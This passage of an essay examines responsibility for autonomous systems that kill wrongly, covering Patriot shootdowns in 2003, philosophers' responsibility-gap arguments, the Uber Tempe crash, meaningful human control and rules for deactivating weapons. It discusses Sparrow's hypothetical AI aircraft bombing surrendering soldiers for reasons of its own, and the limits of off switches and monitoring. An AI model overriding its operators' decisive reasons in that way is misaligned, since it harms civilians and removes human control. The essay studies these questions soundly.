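This trust can be reasonable. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation would get people killed. But in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, and a crew in those conditions should be much more suspicious of a missile symbol. Hawley thinks crews have to adjust their trust to the situation and can learn to do this only through experience.

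The Patriot crews got that experience when one battery shot White down. According to Riggs's sources, the same battery's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles the next day. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. They were apparently right, since the sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. But if one of the fifteen had been a real missile, it could have killed them.

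Better training may not be enough. Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The US military already required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and he says that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. The Army did change its training after 2003 to include false tracks and ways of questioning the computer. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software, especially when events did not go as expected.

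### What the Army could have foreseen

The general kind of mistake was predictable, even though nobody could have predicted that a Patriot would shoot down this Tornado on this night. Hawley says that specialists in his field are bad at predicting when such errors will happen or how many there will be, but very good at predicting what kind they will be. He had described the dangers in a 1992 working paper. After the war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

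There were also more specific warnings. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that testers had seen Patriots mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. In a briefing that Riggs quotes, the Army admitted that a battery in Jordan had experienced false missile tracks before the invasion and that units in Kuwait did not receive this information. Riggs was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were about to fire on a Navy F/A-18. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriots was one of the top concerns in White's last email home.

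Even a low failure rate could lead to fatal mistakes over the course of the war. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each time, the Army should have expected about two fatal mistakes.

### Crew error or an unusable veto?

Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

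In White's case, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004 Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible either, but he told Riggs that the Army should have warned pilots about the false tracks.

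The best evidence that the crews erred comes from another battery, about 100 miles farther south. Riggs's sources say that its screen also began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The crew of the battery that killed White could have called up similar data, including the target's speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check it.

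So crews could veto a shot, but only if they had enough time. The southern crew had more time, and apparently was not about to be hit. A crew at the front that wrongly vetoed a shot could expect to die within seconds. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the computer. The details are hard to confirm because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

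The tactical director's mistake is the hardest to excuse, because an officer who readies launchers should know what they will do next. But the standby arrangement was at most ten days old, and he had only a few seconds to remember its consequences while he believed that a missile was about to hit his troops. A reprimand would have blamed him for a hazard that other people had created.

The officials who left a known IFF fault unrepaired, and those who did not pass on the warning from Jordan, had weeks or years to act, much longer than any crew, and better information. The Defense Science Board remained "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Ding traces the Patriot's problems to how the Army and Raytheon developed its software, with soldiers trying it out only when it was too late to change the basic design.

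## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

In the Patriot shootdowns it is fairly easy to find people who should have done better, because some officials had known about the faults long before anyone fired. Several philosophers expect future weapons to kill people wrongly even when nobody has been careless, and argue that nobody would then be responsible. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, disputes their argument but explains that such a responsibility gap would make it wrong for even a careful and well-meaning army to use the weapons. Worries about proliferation or abuse by governments, by contrast, depend on who has them.

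### Machines that keep learning

Matthias named the problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with how we divide responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who can rely on the manual has control and takes on the responsibility. We apply the same rule to things too simple to need a manual. A woman who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

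A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have prevented all such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to improve.

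Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, but someone who trains a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, can only test it and watch how it behaves. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. If the machine is on Mars or moving around the internet, its makers may not hear about a mistake until much later. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame them for what the machine does, and he doubts that society will give up such machines.

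Matthias considers an objection in a footnote. The manufacturer can predict the lifts' behaviour statistically, for example, that 97 per cent of them will run within 1 per cent of their best performance. Matthias dismisses this because it is no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible for errors they had no guarantee against. The manufacturer knows from the statistic that some people will wait too long, though not which executive will miss which meeting, and he sells the lifts anyway.

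Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers make it treat doubtful cells as cancerous, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have cancer, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 990. The designers know in advance that about 99 healthy people will get a false alarm, but not which ones. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for these errors if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. It seems better to say the designers are responsible but not to blame. They can justify their choice, and patients who get false alarms are entitled to hear that justification.

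Matthias also imagines a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop round a flat because this saves its battery. It runs into a small child and injures him. The lift and the pet are both epistemically unpredictable, but the lift's mistakes mostly make people late, while some of the pet's could hurt children. A maker who lets a robot change its own gait in a family home can foresee a collision without predicting that the robot will gallop.

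### The surrendered soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft acts for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for other robots, and not because it mistook its target or misunderstood its orders. None of its reasons justifies the attack. A human pilot who did the same would face a charge of war crimes.

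Sparrow's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon decides.
3. We cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible for it.
4. We cannot hold the weapon responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such a weapon.

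Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to respect. He argues that if we kill an enemy and nobody is answerable for the decision, we treat him like vermin, and his family will never learn who was responsible or why he died. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal case. His argument covers lawful killings as well as war crimes, because if nobody is responsible for the aircraft's decisions, that includes its decisions to kill soldiers in an ordinary battle.

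The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the air force that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes responsibility. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home.

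Sparrow's comparison with parents supports his argument less than it seems to. We stop blaming parents largely because their grown-up child can take the blame instead, and Sparrow denies that the aircraft can. The aircraft can also be tested in thousands of simulated battles and kept out of service if it does badly, which parents can't do with a child.

Armies would rather hold the commanding officer responsible. If an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, we blame the officer who ordered the shot, because she accepted that risk. Sparrow agrees that this works for existing weapons, so his argument does not apply to the Patriot. He thinks blaming the officer stops working once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Her orders influence what the aircraft does but do not determine it, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the greater the danger of punishing her for a decision she did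 not control.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The officer controlled whether a machine capable of deciding to bomb the prisoners took off, even though she did not control the decision itself.

Sparrow then considers whether the aircraft itself could be held responsible. Holding someone responsible means punishment could be appropriate, and he assumes punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could smash the aircraft or lock it in a hangar, but it is hard to imagine it suffering in a way that would satisfy a victim's family. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in the relevant way, Sparrow thinks it would be a moral person. We should then grieve for its destruction as we do for a soldier's death, and there would be no point in sending it to war to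 spare human lives.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old makes decisions that his commander does not control, but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to stay in this intermediate position for the foreseeable future. An army could still decide to punish the officer, but he thinks this would only move the injustice from the victims to her.

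Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. A pilot may also approve an attack based on symbols that a computer puts on his display. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position.

### Responsibility for sending it

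Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it, even someone nearly competent, such as a learner driver who is handed the car keys and allowed to drive off alone.

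They accept that a gap like Sparrow's can exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything of the kind, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But whoever arms an autonomous aircraft and sends it out to fight is much closer to Kony than to those parents, who did not arm their sons or send them into combat.

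An officer who orders one mission and a minister who approves many take different risks. Suppose that an autonomous aircraft attacks people it should have spared on one mission in 500. The officer takes a risk of 0.2 per cent, and she may be right to take it if the mission is important enough. A minister who approves 1,000 missions should expect about two such attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. Neither of them can predict which mission will go wrong, but the minister cannot call two such attacks unforeseen, and he had the authority to demand a better aircraft.

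This shows only that someone is responsible if sending the aircraft was negligent. If engineers have tested it for years and it makes fewer mistakes than human pilots, sending it may not have been negligent. Simpson and Müller agree that there can then be a death for which nobody deserves blame, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible.

### How much failure is acceptable?

Simpson and Müller use a bridge to explain who is responsible. An engineer does not make a bridge strong enough to survive everything, because the money could be better spent elsewhere. She builds it to a required standard of reliability, which they call the tolerance level. If the bridge collapses because she put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame. If someone drives a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge with a five-tonne limit, the driver is to blame. But if the bridge was built for ordinary floods and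 the worst flood in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame.

For some products, we can only judge reliability over many uses. Suppose the standard for a malaria drug is that it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard. If it does and is worth having overall, the company is not to blame for that patient's hallucinations but may still owe him compensation.

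Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities would have to limit how often a robot may attack the wrong people, engineers would have to build robots that meet that limit, and commanders would have to use them only under approved conditions. The limit might be one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. But non-combatants never agreed to this risk, and the soldiers whom the robots replace would be safer because of it, so the question is whether the risk is fair.

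An example from the philosopher James Lenman shows why the number of deaths does not settle this. Twenty million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of dying, and a government can choose between two policies, E and F. Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone: 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
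| F | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; 1 million people: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people: none; 10 million people: 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone: 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe. Policy G is unequal too, yet it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G, but it may not be available. Simpson and Müller think robots could resemble G. An army that used them would take its own soldiers out of danger, and the enemy's civilians would face a smaller risk than human soldiers would have imposed. Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban": armies must not use robots that would increase the risk to civilians, and even if robots reduce that risk, their makers must get it as low as the technology allows.

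This is the right kind of standard for moral unpredictability because it concerns how often a weapon does wrong, not how often it surprises people. But it is hard to find out whether a weapon meets it, and an army may ignore its test results, as the US Army did with the Patriot. Comparing averages can also hide the danger of identical machines. If one human pilot decides to bomb prisoners, others may refuse, but a fault in shared software could lead every aircraft in the fleet to bomb them on the same day.

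The comparison also assumes that the war would have happened anyway. Suppose that a war would kill 100 civilians if humans fought it and 60 if robots did. If having robots raises the chance that the government goes to war from 20 to 40 per cent, expected civilian deaths rise from 20 to 24. Simpson and Müller call this worry serious but treat it as separate from the question of responsibility.

The numbers are not a full answer to Sparrow, whose argument began with respect. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespectful depends largely on convention. Artillery kills strangers from miles away, and hardly anyone now thinks it more insulting than a bayonet. They expect people to get used to robots in the same way. That may explain why people would stop objecting, but it does not show that they would be right to stop. Sparrow later moved some way towards his critics, arguing in *Robots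 and respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for letting weapons choose their targets in some settings.

### Blame for a kind of wrong

Being unable to predict which run will kill does not excuse the maker of Machine B, and the same goes for the designers of Sparrow's aircraft. Those designers built a machine that chooses whom to kill for reasons of its own, and they could foresee that some of those reasons might be bad.

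Foreseeing the kind of wrong is enough for blame if the risk was not worth taking, or if the designers left out a precaution they could reasonably have taken. AECL, for example, left out the Therac-25's interlocks although it knew the hazard they guarded against. If the risk was justified and the precautions were adequate, as in the drug company's case, foresight supports only a duty to compensate the victims and explain the decision to them.

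Zoe Porter, lead author on *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, examined unforeseen harm in her doctoral thesis and reached a similar view. She treats using an autonomous machine as delegation. In her view, people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result, even though they give up control and knowledge while the machine works. They deserve blame if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

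Neither answer covers everything. Suppose two officers recklessly send identical aircraft on identical missions, and one aircraft bombs prisoners while the other returns without incident. If we blame the officers only for recklessness, they deserve the same blame, and the dead prisoners' families may feel that nobody has answered for the killing itself. Sparrow is right that no human being decided that those particular men should die. But the same is true when a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, and we do not usually conclude that nobody is responsible for her death.

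A responsibility gap remains if the makers took reasonable care and the kind of wrong was unforeseeable. This can happen, but bombing people who have surrendered is no longer an example, because Sparrow described that possibility in 2007.

### Accepting blame in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could voluntarily accept responsibility for whatever the robots do. They call this a "blank check".

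Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call their stricter version a moral gambit. Designers, developers and officers who go ahead with an autonomous weapon know it may do things they cannot foresee. They hope nothing terrible will happen but agree beforehand to take the blame if it does. Neither an order nor their rank can commit them to this. They also have to understand the system well enough to know what they are agreeing to, so Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to buy systems whose workings people can interpret and to keep records of how each one was developed.

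Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill, such as those that disable equipment. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be attacked, but they have not agreed to die because a machine did something its owner never intended. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore agree with Sparrow that the army should not use the aircraft in his example.

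Promising to take the blame also does not make someone deserve it. Suppose a colonel signs such a promise and her machine then wrecks a hospital's power supply through a fault that no reasonable test would have found. She can apologise and resign, and it is good for the victims that someone does, but she acted no worse than a colonel who took the same care and signed nothing.

The promise has practical value if it makes people more careful, which depends on whether those who break it face consequences. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, and that December it announced that it would punish nobody. An officer who has seen this may readily make an open-ended promise. Officers who expected severe punishment, however, could become too cautious and refuse to use a machine that would have saved lives.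 Critics of the FDA describe a similar problem when they say that it approves drugs too slowly because people blame it for harm from bad drugs but seldom for deaths that a delayed drug would have prevented.

### Gaps worth keeping

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because some moral choices leave a person feeling guilty whatever she does. His example is a doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. She can persuade herself that the choice was easy, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the result. Handing the choice to a colleague only moves the burden to another person, so a machine is a better way to pass it on.

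This argument has some appeal in the doctor's case, but it does not help with the surrendered soldiers, because nobody had a duty to bomb them that conflicted with the duty to spare them. Danaher does not claim that every gap is good. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide how the machine will rank patients, and that person faces the tragic choice in a more general form.

Danaher also reports a classification of several responsibility gaps that people tend to confuse. After a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. A government could close the last gap with an insurance fund and leave the other two open. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who doubts that there is a gap. If we can trace the harm to a human, we have someone to hold responsible, and if we cannot, Tigard thinks it is a mistake to demand one. That seems right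 for lightning, but it is less convincing for a weapon that people designed, bought and launched, since they could have chosen not to use it if nobody would be answerable for it.

### What a switch does to the person who holds it

An off switch can close a responsibility gap. Suppose the officer in Sparrow's case has a video link and a button that cancels the attack. If she sees the soldiers raise their hands, has a minute to press the button and does nothing, she is to blame for their deaths, whoever or whatever chose the target. If she first hears about the attack the next day, it is too late for the button to save the soldiers, but she can still ground the aircraft, and she will be answerable if she lets it fly again.

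A switch can also make someone look responsible when she is not. Suppose one officer supervises 20 drones and can cancel any of their attacks. She needs 30 seconds to check a target, so if all 20 drones choose targets in the same minute, she has time to check only two. If one of the other 18 attacks an ambulance, the records will show that she could have cancelled the attack and did not. The army can then blame her instead of the people who gave her ten times as much work as she could do.

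The officer is in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, as the Therac-25 operator at Tyler was. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside it, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers. Adding a switch that nobody can use in time makes this worse, because it moves the blame from people who had months to think about the danger to someone who had seconds, without making the machine any safer.

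### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driver sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, first from a vehicle to an unknown object and then to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting so that false alarms would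 not make the car brake violently. The car began to slow down and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The driver's off switch was the brake, and it worked. The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. If she took a second and a half to react and then slowed by 7 metres a second every second, she would have needed about 59 metres to stop, so she had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact. An attentive driver might well have managed this, even at night, but one who waited for the car to warn her could not have stopped in time.

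The driver deserved some of the blame, because her only job was to supervise the car and she was not doing it. But Uber could easily have foreseen that a person who watches a car drive itself for hours will stop paying attention. It had put two people in each test car until late 2017, then cut the number to one. The Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

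The legal consequences were much less evenly divided. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

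There was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because several people could have foreseen a death of this kind and done something about it. The problem was that different people had the knowledge and the control. Uber's engineers knew, or could have found out, that the software would handle a jaywalker badly, but they were not in the car. The driver could brake, but she had no reason to know that the software was programmed to wait one second in an emergency. A 2025 paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* divides responsibility gaps into epistemic gaps and control misalignments, and a similar distinction is useful here. More research into unpredictable software would help when knowledge is missing, but not when a company already has the knowledge and leaves the control to someone else.

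### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, proposed two conditions for people to have "meaningful human control" over a machine. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Neither condition refers to an off switch.

The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Sparrow's aircraft fails this condition. Its army has a decisive reason not to bomb people who have surrendered, but the aircraft recognises the surrender and bombs them anyway. Uber's car failed it too. The company did not want to run over pedestrians, but the car's software did not treat a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian.

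The tracing condition requires that we can trace what the machine does to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Someone who has formal authority over the machine and access to its controls, but does not understand it, does not meet this condition. The Tempe driver knew that she was supposed to prevent crashes, but she did not fully understand how the car would behave. Some of Uber's engineers understood the software better, but they may have thought the driver was responsible for crashes.

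On this account, a person who approves a weapon's shot may still lack meaningful control over the weapon. The Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado, but the system failed the tracking condition and the crew's training had not prepared them to meet the tracing condition. A machine can also be under meaningful control when nobody is watching it. An insulin pump that lowers the dose while its wearer sleeps does what she wants, in response to the same facts that give her a reason to want it.

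The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. In Tempe, Uber wanted both a smooth ride with few false alarms and to avoid killing anybody. The one-second delay served the first aim but worked against the second, so the software was responding to some of the company's reasons. To say that it failed the condition, we have to judge which reasons should have come first, and a description of the software can't settle that moral question.

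Tracing has a different weakness. An army could meet the condition on paper by training an officer to understand a weapon without giving her the authority to refuse it. She would know what might happen and why people would blame her, but she could do nothing about it except resign. The condition works better if the person who understands the weapon can also keep it out of use. If an army sends out a weapon without such a person, whoever approved the arrangement has made it harder to hold anyone responsible for the deaths that follow, and deserves blame for that even if no one could have foreseen those particular deaths.

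## Rules requiring weapons to be predictable and possible to deactivate

Anyone with the authority to refuse a weapon needs a standard for doing so. The US military's standard is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The Red Cross wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, and governments have been debating such a treaty in Geneva for more than ten years.

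### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not ban these weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", without defining which levels are appropriate.

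Developers must verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, and test again whenever the software changes. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which appears only when the system operates in a complicated environment. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which is sensible because testers will always miss something.

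The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Any AI in the weapon must also follow five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. One is that AI should be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

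The principle does not specify who should have this ability or how fast it has to work. The directive sets something like a deadline only for what it calls operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to end an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". That is the right test, since the ability to stop a weapon is useful only if it works before the harm is done. But a weapon can be approved without being operator-supervised.

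The directive also accepts that some attacks will go wrong. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" rather than eliminating them by never firing. Simpson and Müller would call such a level a tolerance level, but the directive gives no number and leaves the thresholds for risk and reliability to a senior research official.

### What changed after 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) differs from the current version in several ways that affect prediction and stopping.

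| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not choose new targets | No equivalent sentence |
| Waiver of senior review in an emergency | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph requires a legal review |

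The new wording on testing is more honest, because a run of clean trials cannot rule out a rare failure like Machine B's.

The change on lost radio links is more worrying. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. In 2012, designers of semi-autonomous armed drones had to make sure that the drones would not pick their own targets if they lost contact. Under the 2023 directive, the classification depends on whether the weapon has any mode in which it is *intended* to act autonomously. A drone that could choose its own targets can therefore count as semi-autonomous if the military does not intend to use it that way. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the military has already fielded some weapons on this basis, with only policy keeping them from acting autonomously. An officer can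 reverse such a policy quickly, without the rebuilding that would be needed if the drone lacked the ability.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by firing at equipment. The second exemption would probably cover the Patriot, whose computer mistook crewed aircraft for missiles in 2003.

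It is hard to tell how demanding the review is. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked in 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

There is better evidence about monitoring, which matters because nobody can deactivate a system for unintended behavior unless someone notices it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at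 an early stage, so this may improve.

The directive may soon change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. No new version appears to have come out by late November. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what Hegseth would do about the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

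The military's targeting doctrine, revised that April, may explain why officials want the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes its statement that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

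### Which kind of unpredictability should the law forbid?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a much stricter position in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and separately banning those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on their use where civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

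Every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in some respect. The ICRC (2026) itself points out that whoever activates such a weapon does not know beforehand which person or object it will hit, or precisely when and where. A ban based on that alone would cover a gun that shoots down incoming rockets over an empty desert, because its crew cannot know which rocket will come next.

A distinction from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) helps here. In 2020 it separated a system's technical performance, its operation in the field and the outcomes of its use, each of which may be unpredictable. Take a drone that hunts for tanks:

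- Its technical performance is unpredictable if it recognised 98 per cent of tanks in summer tests and nobody knows how it will do in snow.
- Its operation is unpredictable if it recognises tanks perfectly but nobody knows which way it will fly or which tank it will choose, because that depends on what it finds.
- The outcome is unpredictable if it hits the right tank and nobody knew that a family was sheltering in the cellar next door.

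Testing mostly reduces the first kind of uncertainty. The other two remain even when a drone has no faults, and an artillery crew with a map also faces the last one. The rocket-defence gun is operationally unpredictable, but its effects are predictable, so the Red Cross proposal would presumably allow it.

The Red Cross is right to focus on effects. Its standard leaves open what "sufficiently" means, which is partly a moral question about how much risk an army may impose on civilians. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also permit a weapon like Machine C, which kills every time, so the proposal needs its separate ban on targeting people and the existing law of war to prohibit it.

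The ICRC (2019) pointed out that civilian industry already sets strict standards for machines such as factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars. These standards require the machines to be predictable and reliable, to have human supervision, and to have either a way to be deactivated or a fail-safe. The same standards will be harder to meet in war, where an enemy may try to jam or deceive the machines.

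### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

In 2023 the convention's group of government experts recommended that states limit, where necessary, the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. By 2026 the group had agreed on "elements" for an international instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Before the review conference that November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights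 Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

The members did not agree on a binding treaty. After talking through the night, they decided on 21 November to spend two more years developing an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

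States disagree mainly about whether the rules should be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, even though Ukraine has a stronger reason than almost anyone to let its drones act alone.

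### When the radio link fails

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Both armies jam these links. The signal is often worst close to the target, because the drone is flying low and the enemy's jammers are nearby. A pilot who sees a child run out at that moment may press the abort button without effect, because the command doesn't reach the drone. One of the five conditions for a useful stop is that the command reaches the machine.

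Engineers have responded with software that guides the drone for the last stretch of an attack, after the pilot marks a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of attacks that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, an army needs almost seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than two. A treaty is unlikely to persuade an army at war to give up this guidance.

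On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers on Russian airfields with drones hidden in lorries. Its security service said some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. Nobody could recall them, but they were heading for military aircraft at military bases, the sort of target the Red Cross proposal would permit.

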